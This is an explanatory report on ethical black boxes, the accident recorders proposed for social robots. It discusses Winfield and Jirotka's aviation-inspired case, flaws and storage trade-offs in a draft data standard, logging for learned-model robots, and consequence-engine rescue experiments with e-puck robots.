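# Ethical black boxes and ethical reflection in autonomous robots and human-robot teams

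## What an ethical black box is, and what ethical reflection means here

An ethical black box is a recorder that stores what a robot sensed, decided and did, and when, so that people can later find out why the robot caused harm or failed to prevent it. Ethical reflection means reviewing past or planned conduct against moral standards, in a way that can change later conduct. A robot may reflect on its own behaviour, a team of people and robots may reflect together, or developers may reflect on the machine they are building. All of them need evidence of what happened, and a robot without a recorder may leave very little.

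*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a fictional case. An elderly woman lives alone with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls or stops moving. A neighbour finds her collapsed. The robot has raised no alarm, and the paramedics see it wandering about, apparently aimlessly. She recovers, and her family wants to know whether the robot had any part in the fall and why it didn't call for help. They would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill to get an answer, and the manufacturer may have neither the tools nor the procedures to investigate.

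### From the flight recorder to the robot

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry an ethical black box, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and "relevant internal status data". Alan Winfield is a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and Marina Jirotka works in Oxford's Department of Computer Science. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2017) wrote more bluntly that all robots should have one as standard, and that without it nobody will be able to investigate robot accidents properly.

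That claim is probably too strong. In the care-robot case, interviews and photographs can establish a good deal about how the woman came to fall, but not which signals reached the robot's fall detector or what its software did with them. The later papers are more cautious. In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) expect a recorder to make it much easier to discover why a robot made a decision, but they do not guarantee an answer.

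The case for recorders is most pressing for social robots, which are designed to interact directly with people. Factory robots mostly work behind safety cages with trained operators. A care robot works within arm's reach of someone who may be frail or confused, in a home that changes from day to day. It can cause psychological as well as physical harm, for example by deceiving its user or encouraging over-reliance. Winfield and colleagues therefore predict more accidents per robot than industrial robots have had, but the data behind this forecast are thin. Their search for the word "robot" in the US workplace-safety regulator's records since 1984 returned 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. They knew of a shopping-mall security robot that bruised a child's leg only because a newspaper had covered it.

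*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), which also contains a draft data standard, traces the history of the black box in aviation. Royal Air Force crews in the late 1940s used "black box" informally for navigational instruments. Larger aircraft began to carry flight recorders in 1958, and from the mid-1960s the term came to mean those recorders specifically. Early recorders logged little more than the positions of the control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls, while modern ones log over 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings. The robot version would keep the main features of a flight recorder: a rugged and secure unit, time-stamped entries, and limited storage in which new records overwrite the oldest. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event data recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds.

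The comparison is weaker in two places. Aircraft carry a cockpit voice recorder as well, so investigators can hear the crew talking through a problem. A robot has no such conversation to record, so its software must explicitly log its decisions if anyone is to read them later. Aviation also had its first national accident investigation agency in 1915, more than forty years before the flight recorder came into use. Social robots had no equivalent body or procedure when Winfield and Jirotka made their proposal. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, do not assume that aviation practice will transfer wholesale. They see the safety mechanism as the black box combined with a social process of investigation, in which witnesses and experts interpret the data.

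### Why "ethical"

An ethical black box is any system that securely logs a social robot's operational data and marks each entry with its date and time. This definition, from the draft standard by Winfield and colleagues, doesn't mention morality, and the box does not judge right and wrong. A battery level belongs in the record as much as a decision to ignore a cry for help. The word "ethical" refers to the people who deploy the robot, because Winfield and colleagues hold that deploying a social robot without a recorder would be irresponsible. Winfield and Jirotka give a second reason, that the device would be an essential physical part of the ethical governance of such systems, meaning the procedures and values that keep an organisation's conduct to a high standard.

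Other writers give the word "ethical" a broader meaning. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for AI engineers, describes the box as challenging to design because someone must first identify the "ethical metrics" to collect data on. This is considerably harder than logging operational data, since the designer must decide in advance which measurements will turn out to be morally relevant. The catalogue also extends the recording to the human operator, such as the driver of a partly automated car.

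Some experimental robots contain moral rules in the form of an *ethical governor*, a process that evaluates the consequences of possible actions and alters the robot's choice accordingly. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends that the recorder, which plays no part in this evaluation, store the governor's internal states so that an investigator can follow the robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident.

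The term "black box" is also confusing. In AI research, the "black box problem" is the difficulty of seeing how an artificial neural network reaches its decisions, which is nearly the opposite of what the aviation term suggests. A recorder does not solve that problem, because it can preserve a network's inputs and outputs without showing why the network produced those outputs.

### Where the recorder connects

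In outline, an intelligent robot has sensors that collect data about its surroundings and its own body, software that decides what to do, and actuators, such as motors, that carry out the decisions. The recorder receives the sensor data, the decisions (ideally with the reasons for them), the commands sent to the actuators, and the positions the actuators actually reached.

Recording all three feeds lets investigators locate a fault. If the log contains a cry picked up by the care robot's microphones but no decision to call for help, they can look for the fault in the decision software. If the log contains that decision but no message went out, the failure lies in the transmitter or the network. If the sensors registered nothing, the software may have worked as designed but received no data about the cry. Comparing commanded and actual positions also helps, because an arm that stopped short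 of its target may have jammed or run into a person.

Winfield and colleagues admit that this model simplifies a complex set of connected systems. A robot in a smart home may depend on wall sensors and a communication hub that are not part of the robot, so a record of the robot alone can miss a failure in them.

Data must flow only from the robot to the recorder. The authors want the recorder to be passive, with no effect on how the robot operates. A recorder that could influence the robot would be a possible cause of the accident under investigation. They would also like a robot to answer when its user asks "Why did you just do that?", but they concede in a footnote that a robot that consults its own record to answer breaks the one-way rule.

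### Transparency, explanation, accountability and liability

People discussing what a recorder is for often use these words interchangeably, but a robot or its maker can meet one of the requirements they describe without meeting another.

*Transparency* means that a person with the right expertise can find out why a system acted as it did. For example, an investigator might open the care robot's log and see that its fall detector received no data that afternoon. An *explanation* is for people without that expertise. If the woman asks why nobody came, the robot might reply that it lost its connection to the house. Winfield and Jirotka draw this distinction between experts and non-experts, which matters because an explanation can be easy to follow and still be wrong. Webb and colleagues, who want to give their robot a natural-language explainer, say that investigators should not take the robot's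 account at face value. How much transparency is enough also depends on who needs it, so *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft standard for autonomous systems, sets out five stakeholder groups.

*Accountability* means having to answer for what happened. The manufacturer's head of safety is accountable if she must explain to the family why the robot had no second way of raising the alarm. Winfield and Jirotka hold that the AI itself cannot be responsible. Webb and colleagues observe that people who deal with a robot may still treat it as accountable, but this does not settle who ought to answer. A record can also clear someone of blame. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for errors they did not entirely control.

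*Liability* is a legal matter, as when a court orders the manufacturer to compensate the woman for her injuries. In aviation, information from a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue claims. Airlines and hospitals commonly apply a similar rule to their internal inquiries so that staff will speak openly. Winfield and Jirotka's 2017 proposal presented the recorder both as a means of discovering causes and as an essential part of establishing accountability and responsibility, so a single record would serve purposes that aviation keeps separate. The people who maintain the robot have a reason to want less in the log if it can be used as evidence against them.

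### Three kinds of reflection

A robot can revise its own behaviour. In Ronald Arkin's robot architecture, for example, an ethical adaptor restricts what the robot may do after it has caused more harm than expected. In this report, a revision counts as ethical reflection only if the robot applies a moral standard in making it. A care robot that learns a quicker route to the kitchen applies no such standard. If it knocks someone over and then keeps a greater distance from people because it has registered the harm, the change counts as ethical reflection, even if the robot does not understand what it did wrong.

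In a human-robot team, the people review decisions in which the robot had a part. For example, after a robot on a hospital ward wakes a patient who is in pain to give a scheduled dose, the nurses might go through the record with the ward manager and decide that the robot should ask a nurse first in future. Only the people make a moral judgement here, and they may change how the work is divided without revising the robot's rules about harm. Nurses as well as engineers must therefore be able to understand the record.

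Developers reflect on something broader, namely what the robot is for and what it may do to people. In Britain the usual framework is that of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, and its initials spell AREA: Anticipate, Reflect, Engage, Act. As the University of Manchester's *Responsible Research & Innovation and AREA* sets out the steps, researchers

- explore the possible economic, social and environmental impacts of their work (anticipate);
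- examine its purposes and their own motivations, along with the uncertainties, areas of ignorance and assumptions involved (reflect);
- open these questions to wider debate (engage);
- use the results to influence the direction of the research itself (act).

The black box came partly from this procedure. RoboTIPS, the EPSRC-funded project that develops it, began with an anticipation exercise. According to Webb and colleagues, the researchers identified harmful encounters between people and social robots as a likely threat to public trust, then looked for lessons in aviation, a more trusted industry.

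It is hard to say how much difference AREA makes in general. UKRI, the national funding body to which the EPSRC belongs, recommends that all researchers show commitment to responsible innovation, but does not prescribe how and accepts that detailed consideration may sometimes be premature or unwarranted. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot project that surveyed and interviewed funded researchers and PhD students, started from the observation that little empirical work had examined whether training in responsible innovation changes design practices. Accident records could help, since they would let developers compare the harms they anticipated with those that occurred.

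### The claim about public trust

Winfield and Jirotka also argued in 2017 that robots and autonomous systems are unlikely to win public trust without the transparency a recorder provides. They again draw on aviation, saying that people trust airliners partly because the industry is tightly regulated and accident investigations are robust and publicly visible. They call ethical governance necessary but not sufficient for trust, which they do not think any formula produces.

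The survey evidence they cite is about attitudes to robots in general. In two European surveys, the share of respondents with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. In the later survey, 89% thought that autonomous systems require careful management, which suggests that they want some kind of oversight. But in the same survey, 82% of people who had experience with robots viewed them positively, against 60% of those who had none. Familiarity may therefore build trust without any recorder, although people who already like robots may also be more likely to seek them out. The aviation comparison doesn't show how much a recorder adds to trust, because certification, regulation and investigation also contribute to trust in flying and nobody has measured the recorder's share separately.

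A direct test would give people the same care robot, tell a randomly chosen half that it carries a recorder, and see who keeps using it after news of an accident. Some participants in each half would also need to hear the findings of an investigation, since the people who proposed the box say it works only as part of one. The RoboTIPS trials do not provide this evidence. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident and others investigate it from interviews and logged data, to develop and test the investigation process and its technology.

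A rise in trust would not be enough by itself either. Winfield and colleagues list over-trust among the harms that a social robot can do. A useful study would need to check whether people come to trust the safer robots more and the dangerous ones less, because a recorder that raised trust in both would lead people to trust machines they should avoid.

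## Choosing which data the robot records

An investigator can use only what the robot stored, so someone has to choose the data before anything goes wrong. In 2017, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* still treated which data to record, how often, and how far back the record should reach as research questions. The most detailed proposal since then is Winfield's *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Winfield called the standard version 0.1 and incomplete because it specifies only the data and their format. He hoped that a common format would help investigators and let developers adapt one recorder to many robots. The draft is a usable starting point for builders, but it needs changes because it permits a log with no decisions in it and several of its examples break its own rules.

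### The three record types

The draft divides the log into text records, and each record into fields with short labels, such as batL for the battery level. A *meta data* record (MD) identifies the robot and, judging by its labels, the person responsible for it. A *data data* record (DD) describes the log itself, apparently giving the number of stored records and the dates and times of the first and last. The *robot data* records (RD) make up nearly all of the log and contain what the robot sensed, did and decided.

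In the draft's examples, every record also has its own size, date, time and checksum. A checksum is a short number that software calculates from the record's contents. If the record is later corrupted, recalculating the checksum will almost certainly give a different number. This reveals accidental damage, but not tampering by someone who also updates the checksum.

The draft requires some fields, such as the checksum, and makes others optional, such as the WiFi status and a spare field that manufacturers can define. Some flexibility is reasonable because robots have such different hardware, and a robot without a camera can't store pictures. But the decision field is also optional, even though every autonomous robot makes decisions. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft and still produce a log from which nobody can tell what the robot chose to do.

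The draft's example log, included to illustrate timing, has 17 robot data records covering 23 seconds. They include wheel positions, infrared readings, camera images and a user's commands to halt and run, but no decisions. They also omit the commands sent to the motors, for which the draft has a separate field, so an investigator couldn't compare commanded and actual positions. A builder should make the fields for decisions and motor commands compulsory.

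When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest data, as a flight recorder does, so the length of history it holds is its capacity divided by the amount of data written per day. If the robot keeps running after an accident, it can overwrite the records of that accident. The care robot in the earlier example was still wandering about when the paramedics arrived. If its recorder held four hours of data and nobody switched the robot off until the next morning, the records of the fall would be lost. The recorder needs a way to stop overwriting after an incident, or another machine must copy the data in time. Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, planned to have another machine keep a copy for robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital. Each robot would copy its log to a central server when it finished a job and returned to its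 charging station.

### Reading one record

The draft includes a complete record from a simple two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors.

| Field | Stored value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| RD | none | Robot data record |
| recS | 017:00000nnn | 17 fields; the letters stand in for the number of characters |
| ebbD, ebbT | 2022:04:20, 16:40:20:000 | 20 April 2022, 20 seconds after 16:40 |
| batL | 255 | Battery level |
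| actV | 001:-175.54, 002:102.09 | Angles of the left and right wheels |
| irSe | 0.23 from sensor 6, 0.15 from sensor 7, 0.05 from the other six | Infrared readings |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Decision number 20 and the reason for it |
| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum |

In one record, two neighbouring sensors, 6 and 7, gave unusual readings, the software registered an obstacle, and the robot chose action 20. According to a comment printed beside the record, the robot was "turning left to avoid obstacle on right", but an investigator who had only the log could not work this out. The draft lets the manufacturer or operator define each decision number, so the investigator would need their list to interpret "20". The record also doesn't show which side of the robot the sensors are on, or whether a higher reading means a closer object.

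The wheel angles don't show a left turn either, because each angle gives a wheel's position at one moment, and detecting movement takes two records. If the angle resets to zero after each full rotation, even two records may not be enough, because a wheel that has rotated once looks the same as one that hasn't moved.

The builder should store a list of what each decision number means, a diagram of the sensors and a table of units with the log, and keep old versions of them. Otherwise, a software update that renumbers the decisions would make earlier records misleading. Anyone reading the log should also treat a stored reason such as "obstacle detected" with caution, because it is what the software reported and may not be what caused the robot to turn.

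### From the e-puck to the Pepper

Winfield first coded the recorder for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), he lists the data in a Python dictionary, a structure that pairs each label with its values. The list begins with the robot's type, version and serial number, followed by two motor values, eight infrared readings, the battery level and a decision code, where 1 might mean "stop" and 2 "turn left". He suggests adding a parameter and a reason to the code, so that [2, 40, "avoid obstacle right"] would mean the robot turned left by 40 degrees to avoid something on its right. This entry is easier to interpret than the example in the draft standard because it includes the size of the turn and the side the obstacle was on.

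The same dictionary describes the robot and delivers the live data. To adapt the recorder to a new robot, a programmer only has to change the list and write one function to fetch the values. Mitrevski and colleagues use a similar method for their hospital robots, with a configuration file that names each data source and the variables to take from it. They also flatten nested messages, so that a position becomes separate entries for x, y and z. This takes some work during recording but makes the log easier to search.

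In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021), Winfield describes testing his code on a simulated e-puck that followed a black line on the floor and had to get round a potted plant and a group of cylinders. Once a second, the recorder received 16 four-byte numbers, or 64 bytes in total: the time, two wheel angles, two motor commands, three readings from the line sensors and eight from the infrared sensors. It did not receive a decision code. The robot's most important decision was when to switch between its two behaviours, following the line and following the edge of an obstacle. Anyone reading the log would have to guess when the robot switched by looking at changes in the recorded numbers.

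A social robot needs much more than this. The Pepper, a robot with a touch screen on its chest, has 25 sensors, including four microphones and two cameras, and 20 motors. Winfield and colleagues would expect its recorder to store

- compressed camera images, sound, accelerometer readings and touches on the screen;
- the commands to the motors and the actual positions of the joints;
- everything the robot says or displays;
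- the battery level and the state of the WiFi and internet connections;
- the robot's position in its surroundings;
- the high-level decisions of its software.

Ideally, the robot would record both the audio of a spoken command and the speech recogniser's transcript of it. If a user says "don't bring the hot water" and the robot brings it, an investigator can compare the two to find out whether the recogniser missed the word "don't" or the robot received the right text and did the wrong thing. With only the transcript, the investigator could not detect a recognition error.

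Several of these data come from outside the robot or from inside its software. For the care-robot case, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, wanted data from the smart home's sensors, the robot's operating mode, and the robot's estimate of the user's condition. The estimate is easy to overlook. A camera image may plainly show a woman lying on the floor while the robot's software has classified her as asleep and so raised no alarm. An investigator who had the image but not the classification might look for a fault in the alarm.

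CSIRO's *RAI Black Box* also records the effects of the system's actions and the location of each event. Effects are hard to record because a robot may not sense what it has done to someone. For example, it can log that its arm stopped 10 cm short of the target, but if the arm bruised someone, the bruise will appear only in a doctor's notes.

A good way to choose the data is to list the questions an investigation would have to answer and check that the data would be enough to distinguish the possible answers. The recorder in the 2024 exoskeleton trial by Winfield and colleagues stored only 12 values, including electrical signals from the wearer's arm muscles and the position and torque of each elbow joint. The muscle signals show what the wearer was trying to do, and the elbow data show what the machine did. On the day of the trial, a fault kept the muscle signals out of the log, so the investigators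 couldn't be confident about whether the wearer had pushed a colleague, even though they knew the exoskeleton's arms had not moved.

### Keeping the recorder from affecting the robot

Winfield's e-puck code doesn't strictly follow the rule that data flow only from the robot to the recorder. Before each record, the recorder opens a network connection and sends the robot a small dummy message, which he calls in effect a "ping", and the robot answers with its data. The message contains no instruction, so it can't steer the robot, but the robot has to do some work to answer it. A faulty recorder that sent thousands of requests a second might slow down the software that keeps the robot from hitting people.

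According to Winfield, a recorder built into the robot might receive messages that the robot's programs already send to one another, or read a shared area of memory that holds the sensor values, commands and decisions. Shared memory is fast, but the builder must give the recorder read-only access, because a programming error could otherwise change a motor command. Mitrevski and colleagues chose a separate small computer, a Raspberry Pi, that monitors the robot's data traffic. It has its own power supply, so it can't drain the robot's battery and could keep recording if that battery failed.

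Another weakness of Winfield's example is that the code loops until it has received all 64 bytes. If the robot closes the connection after sending only some of them, the loop never ends, and the recorder stops writing without reporting an error. This might well happen while the robot is shutting down or crashing, which is when the record matters most. A builder can fix this by treating a closed connection as an error and logging it.

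Under the one-way rule, the recorder can't send the robot anything, even a warning that the recorder's storage has failed, so the robot may work for months without a functioning recorder. The warning has to go to a person by another route, such as a light on the case or a message to the maintenance company.

### Sampling rates and storage

The draft suggests storing motor and short-range sensor data every 2 seconds by default, and a camera image about every 10 seconds. The robot logs the user's commands and its own replies whenever they occur. Over 24 hours, these settings produce 43,200 sensor records and about 8,640 images.

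The images take up nearly all the space. In the draft's example, each image is 307,200 bytes, so 8,640 images a day take up 2.65 GB. The draft stores them as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters per byte and doubles the total to 5.31 GB. A 32 GB recorder would hold about six days of data, or twelve if it stored the images in their original form. In practice, the daily total would probably be lower. The field is meant for compressed JPEG images, but the example seems to assume one byte per pixel without compression, since 307,200 is the number of pixels in a 640 × 480 image.

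The sensor records take up far less space than the images. The example record has about 250 characters, so a day's 43,200 records come to roughly 11 MB, and one image in hexadecimal takes as much space as about 2,500 records. Sampling the motors slowly therefore saves little space, and it loses a lot of information. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 metres between sensor records and 10 metres between images, so it could hit someone and back away without recording the contact.

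If an event lasts *d* seconds and the recorder takes a reading every *T* seconds, the chance that a reading falls within the event is *d*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. At the draft's default setting of one reading every 2 seconds, a bump that shows up in the accelerometer for 50 milliseconds has a 2.5% chance (0.05/2) of appearing in the log. The table shows how this chance changes with faster sampling, for records of 250 characters.

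| Time between records | Records a day | Distance travelled at 1 m/s | Chance of catching a 50 ms bump | Storage a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 43,200 | 2 m | 2.5% | 11 MB |
| 1 s | 86,400 | 1 m | 5% | 22 MB |
| 0.1 s | 864,000 | 10 cm | 50% | 216 MB |
| 0.02 s | 4,320,000 | 2 cm | 100% | 1.08 GB |

Both the e-puck test and the exoskeleton trial recorded data once a second, which is twice the draft's default rate but still too slow to capture a collision. Ten records a second would take less than a tenth of the space that the uncompressed images need. The recorder can also store the highest accelerometer reading since the previous record instead of the current reading. This would preserve the size of a bump even at a slow rate, though not its exact time.

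Another option is to record only when something changes. Mitrevski and colleagues give each source of data a filter, which can ignore insignificant changes, and a maximum frequency. A robot that stands at its charger all night then fills very little storage. But if an hour has no entries, an investigator can't tell whether nothing changed or the recorder failed. The filter must also compare each reading with the last one it stored. If it compares each reading with the previous one instead, a robot arm that creeps forward a millimetre at a time may never exceed the threshold, and it could press someone against a wall without leaving an entry.

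The two methods could be combined in a design based on a car's event data recorder. The robot's recorder could keep the last 30 seconds of data, at 50 records a second, in a temporary buffer of only about 375 KB, and save them permanently when something triggers it. Choosing the trigger is the hard part. In the fictional care-robot case, the robot never detected the fall, so a recorder that waited for a fall alarm would have saved nothing. Cruder signals are safer triggers, such as a sudden jolt, a motor that can't reach its commanded position, or a lost connection. The recorder should also keep a continuous log at a lower rate, to cover accidents that produce none of these signals.

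In their fictional investigation, Winfield and colleagues gave the team a log of the previous 24 hours, in which the robot had repeatedly lost contact with the hub that passed on data from the home's sensors. This helped to explain why the robot raised no alarm. However, the draft standard lets manufacturers leave out the field for the WiFi connection.

It also helps to store images separately from sensor and motor records. If a recorder with only 1 GB keeps everything in one circular store, with images in hexadecimal, it overwrites all its data after about four and a half hours. If the builder reserves 100 MB for the sensor and motor records, the recorder keeps nine days of them and still keeps about four hours of images.

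Sound can take up even more space than pictures. At 16,000 samples a second and 2 bytes per sample, which is common for speech, one microphone produces 2.76 GB a day. The Pepper's four microphones would produce 11 GB, or 22 GB in hexadecimal. A builder could record one microphone continuously, or keep only the sound around each spoken command. Keeping only the commands would save a lot of space and avoid recording a household's private conversations, but it would lose a cry for help that the robot failed to recognise as speech.

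### Errors in the draft, and whether anyone has corrected them

Apart from the optional decision field, most of the draft's defects are small inconsistencies that people can ignore but that software processing the log may not be able to handle.

- The checksum has three incompatible lengths in different parts of the draft. One is eight hexadecimal characters, as in the example record. A program that expects another length will reject sound records or read part of the checksum as something else.
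- One field label has two meanings, so a program can't rely on the label to interpret the value.
- The WiFi field allows two digits for the signal strength, from 00 to 99, but the example has 255. A program that reads two digits would take a good signal for one of 25.
- The infrared field should contain a two-digit sensor number and a whole number up to 999. The example has three-digit sensor numbers and values such as 0.05.
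- In the timing illustration, the user's command to run again has the same time as the earlier command to halt, 08:40:27.1, although it stands between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. The correct time was presumably about 08:40:39.

The last error is probably a copying slip, but a wrong time like this could mislead an investigator. Going by the times alone, the user told the robot to stop and to start at the same instant. Clock drift can also cause wrong times, so the draft gives records a field for the robot's clock as well as the recorder's. An investigator can then measure any difference between the two and correct for it. The example record of the robot avoiding an obstacle doesn't use this field.

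No corrected version of the draft specification seems to have appeared. Winfield promised in 2022 to extend the specification and publish the later versions. The RoboTIPS project's page *publications and useful links* lists papers up to 2025 but only the original draft of the specification, and the 2024 paper on the exoskeleton also cites the original. Winfield also intended to release the model code as open source once he had fully tested it. The project's page doesn't list a release, though the code may have appeared elsewhere. Mitrevski and colleagues did publish the software for their hospital robots, but it comes from a separate project and has its own format, so it doesn't correct the draft.

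Builders who use the draft will therefore have to fix these points themselves and record their changes. A simple test is to give a programmer who did not work on the recorder a day's log and the written specification, and ask for a program that reads the log. If that programmer can't write one, an investigator probably can't either.

### Robots controlled by learned models

The draft's decision field suits a robot that chooses from a numbered list of actions. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and language instructions into robot movements, may instead produce new target positions for the joints several times a second, without a separate step that selects "turn left" or "put down the cup". The manufacturer could leave the decision field empty or have another program describe the movement afterwards, though that description would be an interpretation rather than a record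 of a choice.

When a machine-learning model controls a robot, the record must contain the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a care robot spills hot tea on the woman it is helping. The investigators first need to know which model was running. The recorder should store a digest of the model file, which is a short value calculated from the whole file that changes if any part of it changes. A name or version number isn't enough if the manufacturer can replace the model under the same name. The recorder should also store digests of the software that prepares the images and converts the model's output into motor commands. A circular log may contain data from before and after an update, so each update needs its own timestamped entry.

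They also need the exact instruction. The woman may have said "I'm thirsty", and a planning program may have turned this into "pick up the cup on the left". If the cup on the left was the hot one, the fault may lie in the planning rather than in the model that moved the arm. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *EBBHRD*, a follow-on project about conversations between people and robots, aims to log and analyse the dialogue, and its design also covers the robot's perception, planning and language processing. It lists the speaker's age and regional dialect among the relevant factors. These could reveal that a robot misunderstands some groups more often than others, but they are also personal data that many users would not want a robot to store.

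The instruction makes sense only alongside everything else the model received, which may include several camera images, the positions of the joints and part of the earlier conversation. The recorder should save the exact images the model used, because images saved every 10 seconds would almost certainly not include them. Many of these models also produce a short sequence of movements at a time, so the arm may still be carrying out a sequence based on an image taken before the woman moved her hand. The recorder should therefore store when the camera took each image, when the model produced its output, and which of the planned movements the robot made. If separate safety software changed a movement, the recorder should store both versions.

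When someone bumps into a humanoid robot, the contact may appear in the camera image, the joint forces and the accelerometer, and an investigator can match these signals only if their timestamps agree. An ISO working group on humanoid robot datasets is drafting a standard on this type of data, ISO/WD 26264-1. Members of the group want such standards to cover the robot's body, the relationships between signals in space and time, the meaning of the task, the history of the data, security and privacy. These categories would also be useful in an accident log, but a standard for datasets doesn't specify what a robot must keep after an accident.

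Remote interventions need their own entries. A person in a control room may take over when the robot gets stuck, and investigators can't tell from the joint positions alone whether the person or the model moved the arm. The recorder should store when the takeover began and ended, which commands the person sent, when those commands reached the robot, and what the person could see at the time. Without a record of what the person saw, a careful operator could seem careless if the video was delayed. The recorder should also store unanswered requests for help, since the lack of an intervention may have contributed to the incident.

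Recording all this takes far more space than the draft's settings require. If a model receives a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels five times a second, at 150,528 bytes per image, a single camera produces 65 GB a day. Compression would reduce this considerably, but the usual methods change the image slightly, and a model rerun on the changed image may produce a different movement. A builder could keep exact images for the last few minutes and compressed ones for the rest of the day. If the robot moves for only two hours a day, recording exact images just during those hours takes 5.4 GB, about as much as the draft's example with its hexadecimal pictures. The recorder would then have no exact images from the times when the robot stood still, including any when it should have moved to help someone.

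## Recording why the robot acted

The decision field in the draft standard holds a number and perhaps a short reason. An investigator can use it to learn what the robot did, but not what other actions the robot could have taken. Suppose a care robot leaves the kitchen while the woman it looks after is reaching for a hot pan. Her family will want to know whether the software evaluated staying as an option, whether it predicted a burn, and how much weight it gave that outcome.

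A record of a robot's ethical reasoning has to contain the options the robot considered, the outcome it predicted for each, the rules or values it used to compare them, and its choice. Investigators need the rejected options to judge whether a harmful action was the least bad one available, and they need the predictions to tell whether the robot acted despite predicting an injury or failed to predict it.

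Only some robots reason in a way that produces a record of why they acted. The clearest examples are robots with a consequence engine, a simulator that predicts the outcome of each possible action before the robot chooses one.

### Winfield's consequence-engine robots

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) starts with a person walking towards a hole and a nearby robot that has four possible moves. The engine simulates each move and gives the robot and the person each a danger value: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

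| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls |

The robot then selects its move with a short rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it chooses among the moves that are safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, because every other move lets her fall.

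If the person will fall whatever the robot does, her danger value is 10 for every move, and the rule makes the robot look after itself just as it would if she were in no danger. A record of which half of the rule applied would not distinguish these two situations, so the log must also store the danger values.

For the experiments, the researchers marked out a virtual hole 60 cm square in a 220 × 180 cm arena. One e-puck robot, A, used the consequence engine. Another, H, stood in for the person and could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole. A motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulator because the e-puck's computer was not powerful enough. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible destinations for A, looking 10 seconds ahead, and predicted what would happen to H in each case.

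On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When H headed for the hole, A left its route and drove into H's path, and H's obstacle avoidance turned H away every time. The researchers then added another stand-in, H2, and started H and H2 at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in about 19 (58%), including 3 (9%) in which it rescued both. It rescued neither in the other 14.

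In one of these failures, A's engine detected danger to both robots after 5.7 seconds. A did not move decisively towards either, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance. It then turned back towards its own goal, reaching it at 21.2 seconds. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes a failed run as "really great dithering (or bad, if you're an H-robot)".

The engine favoured neither H nor H2, and A tried to rescue both at once. A's path alone doesn't show how this happened. The engine might have chosen H in one half-second cycle and H2 in the next, since nothing committed A to its earlier choice. Or it might have kept choosing a point between the two, because the score of each destination was a sum in which both endangered robots attracted A. In the first case A needs some memory of its last choice, and in the second it needs a different way of scoring destinations.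 A log of the scores in each cycle would show which repair to make.

Such a log would also guard against reading too much into the successes. Winfield and colleagues attribute the rescues to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one robot first, and A went to that one. If A had been choosing between two people, an investigator who saw only the final choice might suspect a preference for one person. The log would have to include the fact that the software had not yet detected the danger to the other.

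### A sample decision record

The following example record is invented except for its danger values, which come from the hole scenario.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of decision | 14:03:07.500 |
| Situation | Person 0.9 m from hole, walking towards it |
| Options, with danger to robot and person | Ahead left 0, 10; ahead 10, 10; ahead right 4, 4; stand still 0, 10 |
| Rule | Hole rule, version 3: if danger to the person differs between options, take the lowest |
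| Options rejected | Ahead left, ahead, stand still |
| Choice | Ahead right |
| Tie | None |
| Command to motors | Ahead right, 14:03:07.620 |
| Observed outcome | Contact with person at 14:03:09.100; no fall |

The robot can write the last line, the observed outcome, only after it has acted, but an investigator can then use that line to check the engine's predictions. If the engine regularly predicts falls that don't happen, the robot will keep bumping into people unnecessarily, and the fault will be in its predictions rather than its rule. The outcome still needs cautious interpretation, because although the person in this example did not fall, nobody can observe whether she would have fallen if the robot had stood still.

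The choice and the motor command need separate fields because the engine doesn't drive the robot. Winfield explains on Robohub that the engine runs in parallel with the ordinary controller and inhibits actions it evaluates as bad. The controller could therefore receive the engine's output too late or fail to act on it.

The rule field must also describe what the software actually does. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the e-pucks' software scored each action with a weighted sum of its closeness to the goal, the danger to A, the danger to the others and A's distance from them. The record for these robots should have contained the weights and each part of the sum. Naming the if-then rule would have been wrong, because the robots did not run it.

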